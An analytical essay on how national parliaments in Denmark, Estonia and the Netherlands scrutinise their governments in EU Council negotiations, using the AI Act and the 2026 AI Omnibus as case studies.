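The Danish government first judges how much a Commission proposal matters to Denmark. According to a Danish parliamentary representative in the French Senate's *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective?*, the government must inform parliament about any proposal of consequence, and if the impact on Denmark is major, it must also present its negotiating position. It sets out that position in a negotiating paper and decides when to bring it to the committee.

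The minister then presents the paper, usually a few days before a Council meeting, and discusses it with members. According to the Danish Parliament, the committee only checks whether a majority opposes the paper, and if not, the minister has a mandate. Parties have committee seats in proportion to their seats in the chamber, so the committee can speak for parliament as a whole. A party that raises no objection also commits itself to supporting any Danish legislation that an EU directive later requires.

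From then on the minister has to stay within the paper. If the final text falls outside it, the minister must vote no, even when there are too few opponents to block the law, as an ambassador to the EU told Van Gruisen and Crombez. The government can also come back to the committee with a new paper, as it did on 29 November 2024 for the AI liability directive, a proposal on civil claims for harm caused by AI, according to the committee's agenda (Europaudvalget 2024).

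Mandates constrain some governments more than others. *Parliamentary scrutiny of EU law proposals in Denmark* examines why the Folketing issued mandates on some proposals between 2006 and 2008 but not on others. A single party can start most kinds of scrutiny, but a mandate needs a majority. The minority government of the time therefore had to win over a party outside it, which tended to ask for a mandate when it feared that the government was colluding with its partners abroad. This is the worry Moravcsik described, and the party had enough votes to act on it. A government with a secure majority is much less likely to have a mandate imposed on it.

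Denmark's Social Democratic government got its mandate for the AI Act on 3 June 2022. *Digitaliseringsminister og minister for ligestilling Marie Bjerres talepapir* (Bjerre, 2024), the speaking note of a later digital minister, contains the full text, which has nineteen points. The government attached "importance" to most of them and "great importance" to four: responsible and ethical use of AI, clear definitions, respect for national powers such as security, and consistency with existing law. A member of parliament could check some of the points afterwards, such as whether countries kept the right to organise their own enforcement. Others, such as finding "the right balance" between risks and benefits, would fit almost any outcome.

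Two parties, the left-wing Red-Green Alliance and the right-wing New Right, spoke against the paper. Bjerre later told members that every other party then in the Folketing had supported it. But the committee's one-page record, Europaudvalget (2022), notes that four parties had no members on the committee, so their silence is little evidence of support. The record gives no reasons for the objections. It also does not show whether the government had already adjusted the paper to win the other parties over, which is the kind of influence Putnam's theory predicts.

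### What Council votes reveal

Researchers have looked for the effect of such procedures in the Council's voting records. The two most useful studies both build on Thomas Winzen's scores, which rate how well a parliament's rules equip it to oversee EU policy. *The institutional position of national parliaments in the European Union* (Winzen, 2021) updates these scores, which are based on a dedicated European affairs committee, a role for specialist committees, explanatory memoranda from the government, the scrutiny reserve and the power to mandate. A binding mandate scores 1, and a mandate that the government may depart from if it gives reasons scores 0.5. Most parliaments combine several of these tools, so Winzen treats the differences between them as gradual and finds that the usual split between mandating and document-based systems describes them poorly.

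Hagemann and colleagues collected 1,722 acts that the Council adopted between May 2004 and the end of 2016. At least one government voted against 219 of them (about 13 per cent), and at least one voted against or abstained on 404 (about 23 per cent). Ministers can also vote for an act and put an objection on record in a written statement. Governments attached 1,420 statements to their votes, 77 per cent of them to votes in favour.

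The statistical tests cover only the years up to 2014, because some of the background data stop there. All else equal, a government whose parliament has as much formal power as Denmark's is more than twice as likely to vote no or abstain as one whose parliament has as little as Belgium's or Luxembourg's, which have the least. Such votes are rare, so even a government with a strong parliament goes along with the majority most of the time. Governments with stronger parliaments also submit more negative statements, but not more neutral or positive ones. This fits the idea that they write their objections partly for an audience at home.

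Other domestic pressures have effects of a similar size. A government is roughly three times as likely to oppose a law when many parties share bargaining power in its parliament as when that power is most concentrated. An approaching election makes no clear difference to how governments vote, but a government in the last weeks of its term is more than twice as likely to submit a negative statement as one that has just taken office.

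Van Gruisen and Crombez studied 1,387 proposals that the Council decided by qualified majority between May 2004 and December 2014. They count a no vote, an abstention, or a yes vote with a negative statement as dissent. They report that governments dissented 1,138 times, or in 3.5 per cent of votes, but their main analysis uses 1,338 cases of dissent, which would be about 4 per cent. On either count, individual governments rarely dissented, but at least one did so on 514 of the proposals.

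The main finding is that governments under closer parliamentary control do not dissent significantly more often, but when they do dissent, they more often vote no outright. In a country with a strong parliament, the estimated chance that a dissenting government votes no rises from 15 per cent when Euroscepticism is low to almost 90 per cent when it is high. In a country with a weak parliament, rising Euroscepticism does not make a no vote more likely.

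This result holds only for the fifteen older members, which joined the EU before 2004. Across the whole EU, Van Gruisen and Crombez find no significant effect on the form of dissent. They suggest that newer members may have adapted to the Council's habit of consensus, or may be reluctant to annoy partners who send them large transfers. The measures may also work less well for newer members. Two sets of scores for parliamentary strength agree closely for the older members (a correlation of 0.84) but not for the newer ones (0.41), and the expert survey they use does not class Fidesz, Hungary's governing party at the time, as Eurosceptic.

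#### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how each study measures parliamentary control. Hagemann and colleagues use only Winzen's scores, which measure a parliament's formal powers. Van Gruisen and Crombez doubt that members use these powers without a motive, so they multiply the scores by a measure of Euroscepticism, the average of the share of citizens who distrust the EU and the share of seats that Eurosceptic parties hold. They then compare each country with itself over time.

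Van Gruisen and Crombez compare each country with itself over time, so they can test whether Danish ministers behave differently when Danes become more hostile to the EU. Because formal powers rarely change, this method cannot show whether the Danish committee makes ministers less cooperative than Belgian ones in general. Hagemann and colleagues address that question by comparing countries. They control for national wealth, contributions to the EU budget, and attitudes to the EU among voters and governments, but Denmark and Belgium differ in other lasting ways that could affect how their ministers vote.

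The studies also define opposition differently, since Hagemann and colleagues count "no" votes and abstentions together in their main test. Both findings could therefore be true. Countries with strong parliaments may oppose EU laws somewhat more often on average, while a burst of hostility to the EU at home may change how their ministers express opposition.

Euroscepticism is also an imperfect guide to whether members want to hold ministers to account. De Ruiter and Smeets's *Scrutinizing the Summit* ranks contributions to plenary debates about EU summits on a four-step scale: expressing support or disagreement, asking questions, taking up an alternative position, and instructing the government. Its tentative results are that Dutch members score higher if they belong to Eurosceptic parties, while Italian members score higher if they are party leaders, belong to the opposition, or speak just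 before or after a summit. A measure based on Euroscepticism would probably capture the Dutch pattern but miss much of the Italian one.

### A minister who cannot stop the law

Van Gruisen and Crombez explain their result with a model of a government that prefers the status quo to a proposal but cannot change the outcome. Most dissenting governments are in this position, because the presidency usually puts a text to ministers only once there are enough votes to pass it.

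Such a government can gain by dissenting politely. If it abstains, or votes yes with a negative statement, other governments see that it disagreed without being obstructive and may owe it a favour. This benefit is *b* in the model. One ambassador said that a statement could still help to extract a favour two years after the government recorded it. A plain yes brings no such benefit because it leaves no record of the disagreement, and an outright no brings none because other governments regard it as hostile.

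Parliament sees the minister's vote and decides whether to hold the government to account through hearings, questions or the threat of a no-confidence vote. Doing so lowers parliament's payoff by *c*. Voters want ministers to vote no on laws that voters oppose, and they reward parliament with *m* if the minister does so or if parliament punishes a minister who doesn't. The punishment lowers the government's payoff by 1 − *c*, so a parliament that loses less from oversight can also hurt ministers more.

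We can solve the model by working backwards from parliament's decision. After a no vote, parliament has nothing to punish and gets *m* without acting. After an abstention, it gets *m* − *c* if it acts and nothing if it doesn't, so it acts only if *m* is greater than *c*. The government anticipates this. A no vote is worth 0 to the government, and an abstention is worth *b*, minus the punishment if parliament will act. The government therefore votes no only if *m* exceeds *c* and 1 − *c* exceeds *b*.

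Suppose that the goodwill is worth 0.5 and the voters' reward is 0.6. Three parliaments differ only in how costly they find oversight.

| Cost of oversight (*c*) | Does parliament act after an abstention? | Punishment (1 − *c*) | Value of abstaining to the government | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes, because 0.6 is more than 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | Votes no |
| 0.55 | Yes, because 0.6 is more than 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 | Abstains or adds a statement |
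| 0.7 | No, because 0.6 is less than 0.7 | None in practice | 0.5 | Abstains or adds a statement |

The parliament with a cost of 0.3 gets the vote it wants without holding a hearing. The parliament with a cost of 0.55 holds a hearing and punishes the minister, who abstains anyway because goodwill in Brussels is worth slightly more than avoiding the punishment. Studies of parliamentary activity can therefore mislead, because a researcher who counted hearings would conclude that the second parliament was more powerful.

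The goodwill is worth less when another government has already broken the consensus. If *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the parliament with a cost of 0.55 gets its no vote after all, because a punishment of 0.45 now exceeds the benefit. This fits the voting data for the older member states, where a dissenting government is more likely to vote no when others do.

The model assumes that parliament and government want the same policy and disagree only about how the minister should behave towards colleagues. It therefore leaves out the conflict that worries Moravcsik most, in which a minister privately likes a law and hides that from parliament. It also leaves out ministers who oppose a law but vote yes without comment, because in the model a polite objection is always better for the minister than silence. If real ministers often stay silent, both studies undercount opposition.

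#### How much a "no" is worth

A harsher form of dissent would have changed the outcome for only 8 of the 514 contested proposals, or 1.6 per cent. One was a 2011 directive on road charges for heavy goods vehicles. Spain and Italy voted against it, Ireland, Portugal and the Netherlands abstained, and the UK and Sweden voted yes with negative statements. Either the UK or Sweden could have blocked it by abstaining.

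In the other 506 cases, the choice between a no, an abstention and a complaint affected the government's reputation but not the law's content, which was already fixed, or whether it passed. Strong parliaments seem to have a clearer effect on how ministers present a result than on the result itself, which is close to what Moravcsik would expect and also fits Stasavage's argument about posturing. Van Gruisen and Crombez suggest that parliaments might be wise to give their ministers more room, because governments that keep voting no risk being ignored in later talks.

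Individual cases can show a stronger effect than the averages. In June 2016 the Dutch justice minister, Ard van der Steur, opposed the creation of an EU prosecutor's office to combat tax fraud, although he had played a large part in negotiating it. The Dutch parliament had voted against the idea before the Council met. Few outside observers would dispute that the parliament changed the minister's vote. It is harder to say whether it improved the outcome for the Netherlands, since the vote came after the Dutch had put their negotiating effort into the text.

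### What the Estonian committee changed

Committees decide before the Council votes, so their decisions are a better place than the votes to look for changes to a government's position. In Estonia the government must follow the position of parliament's EU Affairs Committee unless it can justify departing from it. In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *The Role of National Parliaments in EU Policy Coordination*, Meier (2025) coded more than 3,200 decisions the committee took between December 2009 and the end of 2024.

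The committee supported the government about seven times in ten and merely took note of its position in most of the remaining cases. It amended the position in about 10 per cent of decisions when a member of the governing coalition chaired the meeting, and in about 7 per cent when an opposition member did. The difference is not statistically significant. The chair's party probably matters little, because the opposition member is usually the deputy standing in for an absent chair, and the coalition still has the votes. Meier counts only four outright rejections in fifteen years.

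An amendment rate of 10 per cent can suggest a committee that approves almost everything or one that is fairly active. It amounts to more than 270 changes over the period, which is more direct evidence of influence than anything in the Council's voting records. But the figure excludes any changes the government made in anticipation of the committee's objections, and it doesn't show how large the amendments were or whether Estonian negotiators gained anything from them in Brussels.

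The type of item mattered far more than the chair. The odds that the committee would amend or reject a position were about six times higher for an EU legislative proposal than for an item on an upcoming Council agenda. Meier thinks members put their effort into proposals because these carry legal weight. Timing probably matters too, since a proposal is open for months and a meeting agenda only for days. A Dutch member of parliament told de Ruiter and Smeets that files vanish into the Council's working parties and reappear on the ministers' agenda when it is too late to change much.

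Telecommunications ministers handle most AI matters in the Council. The Estonian committee amended positions on transport, telecommunications and energy comparatively often, but after controlling for other factors, Meier finds no significant difference from agriculture, the baseline. The committee was more likely to change positions on the environment and on education and culture, and much less likely to change those on foreign affairs. Meier does not find that the committee became more assertive over time.

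These figures are best treated as approximate because one person classified the decisions, the early minutes are sparse and the parliament has not published all of them. The thesis also used Google's Gemini model to sort topics into policy areas, though the author checked ambiguous cases by hand.

The AI Omnibus shows the Estonian system under normal time pressure. The government approved its position on 12 February 2026 and sent it to parliament the same day (Vabariigi Valitsus, *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta*, 2026). That was twelve weeks after the Commission published the proposal, and it left members 29 days in which an amendment could still reach the negotiators before the ambassadors adopted the Council's position.

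### Objecting directly to the Commission

The early-warning system gives national parliaments eight weeks to object to a Commission proposal without going through their ministers. They have not used it much. Ares Castro-Conde (2022), in *The Early Warning System (EWS)*, counts 489 such objections, known as reasoned opinions, between December 2009 and 3 September 2021. The EU had 41 parliamentary chambers for most of that time, so this is about one objection per chamber per year.

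Only three proposals drew enough objections to force a review, known as a "yellow card". The Commission withdrew only one of them, Monti II, a decision Ares Castro-Conde also attributes to the proposal's lack of support in the Council. De Wilde and Raunio doubted the procedure's worth, and Ares Castro-Conde's study recommends abolishing it. The European Parliament's rapporteur on the subject commissioned the study, and the Parliament has its own interest in who represents citizens in EU law-making, but the counts of reviews and withdrawals do not depend on the recommendation.

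Miklin, in *It works! The Early Warning Systems and national parliamentary scrutiny*, replies that counting objections misses the system's main effect. The paper compares the Austrian and Dutch lower houses before and after the system began. Once parliaments had an official role in EU law-making, people expected them to perform it. Both houses reorganised how they check proposals and tried more often to influence their own governments' positions.

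If Miklin is right, the yellow cards matter less than the habits parliaments acquired while preparing to use them. But the evidence comes from two countries and shows attempts rather than successes. Meier's Estonian figures cover almost the whole period since the system began and show no significant rise in amendments, which suggests that the effect did not spread everywhere.

Several chambers sent opinions on the AI Omnibus. On 24 February 2026, the Austrian parliament received a Council of the EU document containing an opinion from the Czech Senate. The Italian Senate's submission arrived the same day, but the Council's secretariat dated the note forwarding it 10 March (Council of the European Union, *Cover note*, 2026). The Council's note on a letter from the Dutch Senate, which had arrived on 5 March, is also dated 10 March. The ambassadors adopted their position on 13 March. An Italian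 or Dutch minister could have heard from the senate at home long before that, but the other governments had little time to consider these texts.

### The foundation-model dispute of 2023

Negotiations on the AI Act nearly stalled in November 2023 over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. But the text negotiators agreed in December included binding duties.

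It remains unclear what the French, German and Italian governments told their parliaments before they took this position, so the episode is not evidence that they either consulted or bypassed them. Their opposition mattered more than a single no vote usually does, because together they needed only one more state to form a blocking minority. A parliament in one of these countries that wanted binding rules would have had more to gain from changing its government's mind in October than from any vote at the end.

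Denmark's record on the same dispute is easier to follow and does not reflect well on the mandate system. ChatGPT became popular about half a year after the committee approved the Danish paper, and Bjerre acknowledged that the paper did not directly address such models. The government relied on the paper's general wording about responsible use and a risk-based approach to press for transparency duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on the most powerful.

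Bjerre gave members an example to explain why. A small Danish company adapts a general image-recognition system to detect breast cancer. Its product now counts as high-risk, so the company has to document how the system works and how well it performs. It can hardly do that without technical information from the developer of the underlying system, and Denmark wanted the law to require developers to provide it.

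The mandate did little to determine the Danish position, which may well have been sensible. The same paper asked for a "technology-neutral" law, and Bjerre explained that this meant regulating uses of AI rather than the technology. A Danish minister could have quoted that line to justify siding with France, Germany and Italy. Members had approved wording loose enough to cover both sides of the biggest argument in the final negotiations.

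Parliament's digital committee questioned the minister about the mandate at a hearing on 10 January 2024, after the negotiators had already closed the deal. On 9 February, the foreign ministry forwarded a written note on the agreement to the European Affairs Committee (Udenrigsministeriet, *Aftale om forordning om kunstig intelligens*, 2024). Bjerre assessed the result against the government's own priorities and found that the government had achieved nearly all of them, which was not difficult because the priorities were so broad.

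A stricter mandate would have had its own drawback, because a paper that set out detailed rules in June 2022 would have been out of date by the following spring. The more promising remedy is a new mandate when the subject changes, as the government sought on AI liability in 2024. Waiting for ministers to ask lets them choose the timing, so a committee that wants this would have to set the conditions in advance. For example, it could require the government to return if the Council starts to discuss a type of system that the paper does not mention.

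### What would settle the argument

Final votes cannot establish whether parliaments change what their ministers seek, because ministers have finished negotiating by then. Other research has produced mixed results. Of 29 studies on the effects of parliamentary oversight rules that Winzen reviewed, fourteen found an effect, eight found one with qualifications and seven found none. Only eight of the 29 examined governments' preferences, bargaining success or votes (including votes in the European Parliament), and many of the rest examined what parliaments themselves do.

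Researchers lack data on governments' positions before the committee meets, just after it meets, during the working parties' discussions, and when the Council settles its text. The Council does not systematically record who asked for what behind closed doors, so researchers would have to reconstruct much of this from interviews and leaked drafts. They would also need to know what the committee wanted, because they could not judge its influence from an unchanged position if it had agreed with the minister from the start.

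Suppose two governments begin at 5 on the scale of AI testing rules used earlier, where 10 is strictest, and their parliaments would prefer 3.5. Only the first government's parliament can issue binding mandates. If Putnam is right, the first government moves towards 3.5 before or during the talks and the second stays at 5. If Moravcsik is right, both argue for 5 in private, and the first adds a statement to the minutes to reassure its parliament. If Stasavage is right, the first government holds out for 3.5 in front of its MPs even after it learns that nobody else will accept it, and has less say in the final text. The recorded vote could be the same in all three cases.

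Denmark would be a good place to start, because the Folketing issues mandates on some proposals but not others. Researchers could compare how far Danish positions moved in each group. Parties ask for mandates when they already distrust the government, so researchers would have to allow for other differences between the two groups. A sudden change in a parliament's powers, or a shift from a majority to a minority government during a negotiation, would give a cleaner comparison.

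The evidence needed for the dispute of November 2023 consists of the dated briefings that ministries in Paris, Berlin and Rome sent to their parliaments that autumn, any committee minutes from the same weeks, and the successive drafts that the three governments proposed in Brussels.

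## Whether scrutiny reserves buy parliaments time and influence

A committee needs time to examine a text before it can press its minister on it. The scrutiny reserve is supposed to provide that time, because other EU governments hold off adopting a law as a courtesy while the reserve stands. But they can still agree on a common position before then. When the Dutch Senate used a reserve on the AI Omnibus in early 2026, the member states' ambassadors adopted their common position four days before the senators were due to question the minister.

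### Why the talks carry on

The House of Commons was the first parliament to introduce the reserve, with a resolution of 30 October 1980, according to Knutelská's *National Parliaments in the Council*. Under later versions of the rule, which the Commons adopted in 1998 and the Lords in 1999, a minister could not agree to a proposal in the Council while the scrutiny committee was still examining it or it was waiting for a debate. The rule covered political agreements and common positions as well as final votes. A minister could agree early in special circumstances, but then had to justify the decision to the committee.

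France introduced its own scrutiny reserve through a prime minister's circular in 1994. Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands also have formal rules, and some governments enter reserves without a domestic rule. The Council's rules of procedure do not mention the practice, so it rests entirely on custom.

A government's representative can announce a reserve in a working party, in Coreper or at a meeting of ministers. The talks then continue, and the country still takes part in them. By custom, the Council delays only the final adoption until the government has lifted its reserve. On the AI Omnibus, final adoption came months after the ambassadors had fixed the Council's position. The custom therefore gives a parliament extra time at the stage when that time is least useful.

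Majority voting weakens the custom further. If the Netherlands alone holds back, the other 26 states still represent about 96 per cent of the EU's population, far more than a qualified majority needs, so they can stop waiting whenever they choose. A reserve should have more influence when the presidency is a state or two short of a majority, or in the few fields where the Council needs unanimity, because the others then need that government's agreement.

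A reserve also contains no demand. A minister with one can tell other governments only that parliament has not finished its scrutiny, so they learn that it is interested in the file but not what would satisfy it. A Danish minister with a mandate can tell them which outcomes parliament has ruled out, and in Schelling's account, a negotiator gains strength from a limit that the other side can see.

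Knutelská notes that some governments seem to enter a reserve to give their own position more weight, by signalling that parliament cares about the issue. A reserve entered for this reason is not evidence that parliament controls the minister.

### Who used reserves between 2004 and 2009

Knutelská searched the Council's public documents for the phrase "parliamentary scrutiny reservation" and recorded which country had entered each reserve, on what subject and at which level of the Council. The search found 809 reserves on 444 issues from May 2004 to mid-2009. Of the 27 member states, 21 entered at least one reserve, but Denmark, the UK and France accounted for 71 per cent of the total.

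| Country | Reserves | Still standing when ministers met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 239 | 8 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 215 | 20 | 9% |
| France | 117 | 13 | 11% |
| Malta | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| Poland | 41 | 6 | 15% |
| Netherlands | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Fifteen other states | 97 | 22 | 23% |
| All | 809 | 79 | 10% |

Governments had lifted nine out of ten scrutiny reserves before the file reached ministers. The data cannot show whether they did so because their parliaments had finished in time, as they should under the system, or because the deal was done and holding out was pointless.

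Mandating and document-based systems produced almost the same number of reserves, 391 and 382. Five per cent of the reserves from mandating countries were still standing at ministerial level, against 13 per cent from document-based ones. Knutelská takes this as a sign that parliaments with mandates fit their work more closely to the Council's timetable, though the difference was smaller than expected. Denmark supplied 239 of the mandating countries' reserves, and the UK and France supplied 332 of the document-based countries' reserves, so the comparison may mostly reflect practices in those three countries.

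The true number of reserves is probably higher than Knutelská's count. The Council systematically files the minutes of ministers' meetings, but not the papers from working parties and Coreper, where most reserves appear. Officials do not have to record every reserve, and the Council does not publish every document that mentions one. Knutelská also left out files that began before May 2004 and reserves that documents did not attribute to a named country.

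Even a complete count would measure activity, not influence. Britain's rule applied to any proposal still under scrutiny, even if no member objected to it, so a thorough committee with many proposals to review would be expected to produce a large total. Knutelská counts the reserves that governments entered but not the occasions when a minister agreed to a text without waiting for the committee, so the UK's 215 reserves cannot show how firmly the rule held once a minister wanted a deal.

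### The Dutch Senate and the AI Omnibus

Finding out what a reserve achieves means following one through a negotiation, and the Dutch case has left an unusually full trail of letters and transcripts. In the Netherlands, a chamber of parliament can decide that an EU proposal is so important that it wants special arrangements for receiving information about it. The government must then enter a reserve. The legal basis is Article 4 of the act that approved the EU's Lisbon Treaty, as the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de voorzitters van de vaste commissies voor Digitalisering* (2026) records. (The Eerste Kamer is the Senate, and the Tweede Kamer is the lower house.)

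The Senate's reserve covered both the AI Omnibus and the Digital Omnibus, the companion proposal on data protection (also called the data omnibus).

| Date | Brussels | The Hague |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes both proposals | |
| 12 December | | Government sends parliament its assessment and its position |
| 24 February 2026 | | Senate decides on the reserve |
| 6 March | | Government warns of an early decision and asks the Senate to lift the reserve |
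| 13 March | Ambassadors adopt the Council's position on the AI Omnibus | Government answers the Senate's written questions |
| 17 March | | Hearing and six promises |
| 24 March | | Senate lifts the reserve |
| 6 May | Last trilogue on the AI Omnibus | |
| 13 May | Ambassadors approve the deal | |
| 26 May | | Second hearing |
| 29 June | Ministers adopt the law | |

The government also had misgivings about the AI Omnibus. It welcomed the parts that cut paperwork but wanted changes to several others. It repeatedly asked the Commission for a formal impact assessment, but the Commission refused.

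On 6 March, Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary (junior minister) for the digital economy, wrote to both chambers. Her letter to the lower house, *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026), reports that the Cypriot presidency would probably put the compromise to the ambassadors on 13 March, instead of at the end of the month as previously planned. The previous timetable would have left time for the Senate's hearing on 17 March. Aerdts explained that the reserve would prevent the government from endorsing a text it liked, which could weaken the Dutch position on both files for the rest of the talks. She had asked the Senate to lift the reserve on the AI Omnibus, but the government would respect the reserve if the Senate kept it.

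Aerdts's letter also compared the expected Council text with what the Netherlands had wanted. The Commission had proposed to end the duty to register AI systems that firms use in high-risk settings but judge not to be high-risk. The Dutch government had opposed that and expected the Council to keep the duty. It also expected the Council to meet two other Dutch aims, letting firms process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias only where strictly necessary, and stopping the start date of the high-risk rules from depending on a Commission decision. Enough governments seemed willing to ensure that the EU's AI Office would not intrude on national powers over the police and courts. The Dutch had lost one point, a shorter delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, because too few governments supported it.

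#### 13 March

The Senate did not lift the reserve in time. Aerdts's reply to the Senate's written questions, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Beantwoording vragen Omnibus AI, Omnibus Digitaal en Data Unie Strategie* (2026), is dated the day of the ambassadors' meeting. In it she wrote that the government would maintain the reserve and keep to its December position until the hearing on 17 March. Four days later she was still asking senators to lift the reserve.

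So the Dutch ambassador almost certainly held the reserve on 13 March and did not endorse the Council's position. None of these documents records what the ambassador said or whether the other ambassadors treated the reserve as an abstention. The ambassadors adopted the position that day. The Senate's reserve had prevented the government from supporting a text that met most of its concerns, but had not delayed the text's adoption.

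#### The hearing

Sixteen senators met Aerdts and Van Bruggen, the state secretary responsible for data protection law, on the evening of 17 March. The committees had set aside 90 minutes for the two proposals and finished in 83 (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een mondeling overleg*, 2026). The Senate had appointed rapporteurs for the first time, Mary Fiers and Cees van de Sanden. They opened with a long, well-prepared list of concerns, mostly about the Digital Omnibus. Several of the other senators had no questions. Senator Perin-Gopie asked whether the Council had adopted a position the previous Friday, and Aerdts nodded.

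What the Senate did get was a set of promises, which the rapporteurs had drafted and the government accepted. It undertook to:

1. report on both files before each meeting of telecommunications ministers, even when neither was on the agenda;
2. inform the Senate in good time about options before the Council or its working parties that would affect important parts of the proposals or the Dutch position;
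3. warn it in good time if the government expected to depart from its declared position;
4. warn it in good time if negotiators seemed likely to add substantial new elements or remove important ones;
5. inform it in good time when a deal or final compromise was imminent, so that senators could study the draft and, if they wished, debate it in plenary;
6. assess the final result against the original Dutch aims.

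Four of the six depend on the phrase "in good time", and none specifies a number of days. Aerdts added that the Council's confidentiality rules still bound her. There was no penalty for breaking the promises.

The committees then discussed how quickly they could lift the reserve. The ordinary procedure would have taken up to two weeks, but the chamber settled on holding a committee meeting and a plenary decision on the same day. On 24 March, after four weeks, the Senate lifted the reserve without a debate or a vote. Only Forum for Democracy's members asked for their disagreement to be recorded (Eerste Kamer, *Hamerstuk*, 2026).

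#### Whether the government kept its promises

It did not keep the fifth promise on the AI Omnibus. After an attempt to close the deal in trilogue failed in the spring, the rapporteurs wrote to ask where matters stood, hoping to act before the next round. They received the answer after that round had produced an agreement.

Aerdts began the second hearing, on 26 May, with what she called a "mea culpa". According to the transcript, the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026), she said it had become clear at the end of April, during the parliamentary recess, that governments as well as the European Parliament supported moving some product laws within the AI Act annex that determines how far the act applies to AI built into products. This was the main change from the Council's March text. Aerdts accepted that she could have told the Senate at the time.

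She argued that a letter could have said little more than that this was the main point under discussion. Governments were changing their positions up to the highest political level in the last days before 6 May, and a letter written then would have been out of date within an hour. She has a point about the final days, but her argument does not cover the end of April, when a short note naming the disputed change would have been accurate and useful. Fiers replied that the government could send such letters in the middle of the night and during the recess.

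An internal memo, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Akkoord Omnibus AI* (2026), suggests another reason for the silence. In it, officials advised Aerdts on 12 May to write to the lower house about the AI omnibus agreement. The opening paragraph cites the government's information agreement with that chamber but not the one with the Senate. This could be a matter of drafting, but it would also fit a ministry that had not yet made the newer promises to the Senate part of its routine.

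The government did better on the Digital Omnibus. On 18 June the two state secretaries wrote to the Senate that the presidency planned to take a compromise to the ambassadors on 26 June, which gave the Senate eight days' notice (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The member states did not agree their position until October. The embarrassment of 26 May may have improved the ministry's habits, but the Digital Omnibus was also moving more slowly, which makes it easier to give notice.

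### What the Senate gained

The reserve failed on the decisive texts because the hearing came too late for the Council's position and the warning about the May deal never came. The Senate was partly responsible. It had the government's position from 12 December but took 74 days to place the reserve, leaving 17 days before the Council's text closed. If it had demanded the same six promises before Christmas, they would have been in force for most of the Council's negotiations.

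The Netherlands also failed to slow the talks by other means. The rapporteurs of both chambers visited Brussels together on 14 April. *Verslag van EU-rapporteurs van de Tweede en Eerste Kamer* (El Boujdaini, Van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dutch diplomats told them several governments wanted better evidence for the proposals, but did not want it enough to delay or stop the process. They also heard that the European Parliament had held technical meetings as often as three times a week and had itself been surprised by the pace. A special working party, the Antici group on simplification, handled the file directly under the ambassadors, and its negotiators were not the usual experts on AI. A committee that followed AI through the ordinary working party would therefore have been following the wrong group.

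Dutch legislators were capable of assessing the proposal, but they often worked from an outdated text. The best example is the careful opinion on the AI Omnibus by the lower house's temporary committee on fundamental rights and constitutional review (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele Toetsing*, 2026). The committee noticed that systems sold before the new start date would largely escape the high-risk rules permanently unless their makers changed them significantly, so a longer delay would exempt more systems and give firms a reason to rush products to market.

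The opinion is dated 2 April, 20 days after the ambassadors' decision. The committee relied on Aerdts's letter for the contents of the Council's compromise, so it could write only that two of its concerns had "probably" been met. It could not tell from the letter which duties to train staff in the use of AI would remain. It cited media reports for the European Parliament's position, which included a ban on AI that makes fake nude images. The committee also noted that members could question the Commission directly, but that the Commission usually takes up to three months to answer.

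Senators were also handicapped because nobody had measured what the proposal would do. The Commission told the rapporteurs that a formal impact assessment would have taken about six months. Van de Sanden quoted a letter from the Danish parliament's European committee, which had found such assessments for only 14 of 64 important proposals over the previous 14 months.

The reserve had real but small consequences for the government. The government disliked it enough to ask for its removal in writing and again at the hearing, which shows that the Senate had bargaining power. But the Senate gave up the reserve for little in return. In the letter of 6 March, Aerdts had asked for relief only on the AI Omnibus, where the Council had already decided by the time of the hearing. The Senate lifted the reserve on both files, including the one that worried senators and ministers far more, before it had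 seen whether the government would keep its word. When the government then broke a promise, the consequence was an apology to six senators.

No Dutch position seems to have changed because of the reserve. On 13 March the government was still defending its position of 12 December, adopted ten weeks before the Senate acted, and on 26 May Aerdts told senators that the government had kept to that position in the final talks. The four successes she listed at the first hearing, on registration, sensitive data, start dates and supervision, match points in her letter of 6 March.

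The final law has fixed start dates, as the Dutch government wanted, but they are the latest dates in the Commission's original proposal, so the government did not get the shorter delay it also wanted. The reserve could not have affected adoption on 29 June because the Senate had lifted it three months earlier.

The lack of change is weaker evidence against the reserve's influence than it seems, because the Senate and the government mostly agreed. The reserve may have strengthened the government's resolve in unrecorded ways, but nothing in the letters or transcripts suggests that it did.

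### The government's objection

Aerdts told the first hearing that the reserve made it hard to argue a case in Brussels and then announce that the Netherlands could not vote on it. Other governments and the presidency might conclude that the Dutch government was undecided or lacked its parliament's support. Talks sometimes speed up without warning, and a country whose every statement is provisional may miss its chance to influence them.

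The objection deserves weight, and more under majority voting than under unanimity, because the Netherlands could not block anything alone. It got the registration duty back by persuading other governments, and persuasion depends on those governments believing they can rely on Dutch support. A reserve gives the presidency a reason to seek a majority without the Dutch.

The AI Omnibus does not show that this happened. The reserve was in force for the last 17 days before the Council's position, and by the end Aerdts said she was satisfied with the text apart from very small points. During the same weeks she reported growing support for Dutch concerns on the Digital Omnibus. She may have been right about the risk but lucky in the result, or the other governments may have treated the reserve as a familiar formality. According to the government, the one Dutch aim that failed, the shorter delay,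 had too little support for reasons unrelated to the Senate.

Senator Fiers, who had proposed the reserve, said she wanted the Senate to be well informed and had never meant to send ministers to Brussels with their hands tied. Another senator, Van Hattem, wondered why the reserve was an obstacle at all if it only produced an information agreement. Both remarks show that the Dutch procedure is odd, because it puts pressure on the government in Brussels, where it needs freedom to negotiate, to get a concession it could simply grant in The Hague.

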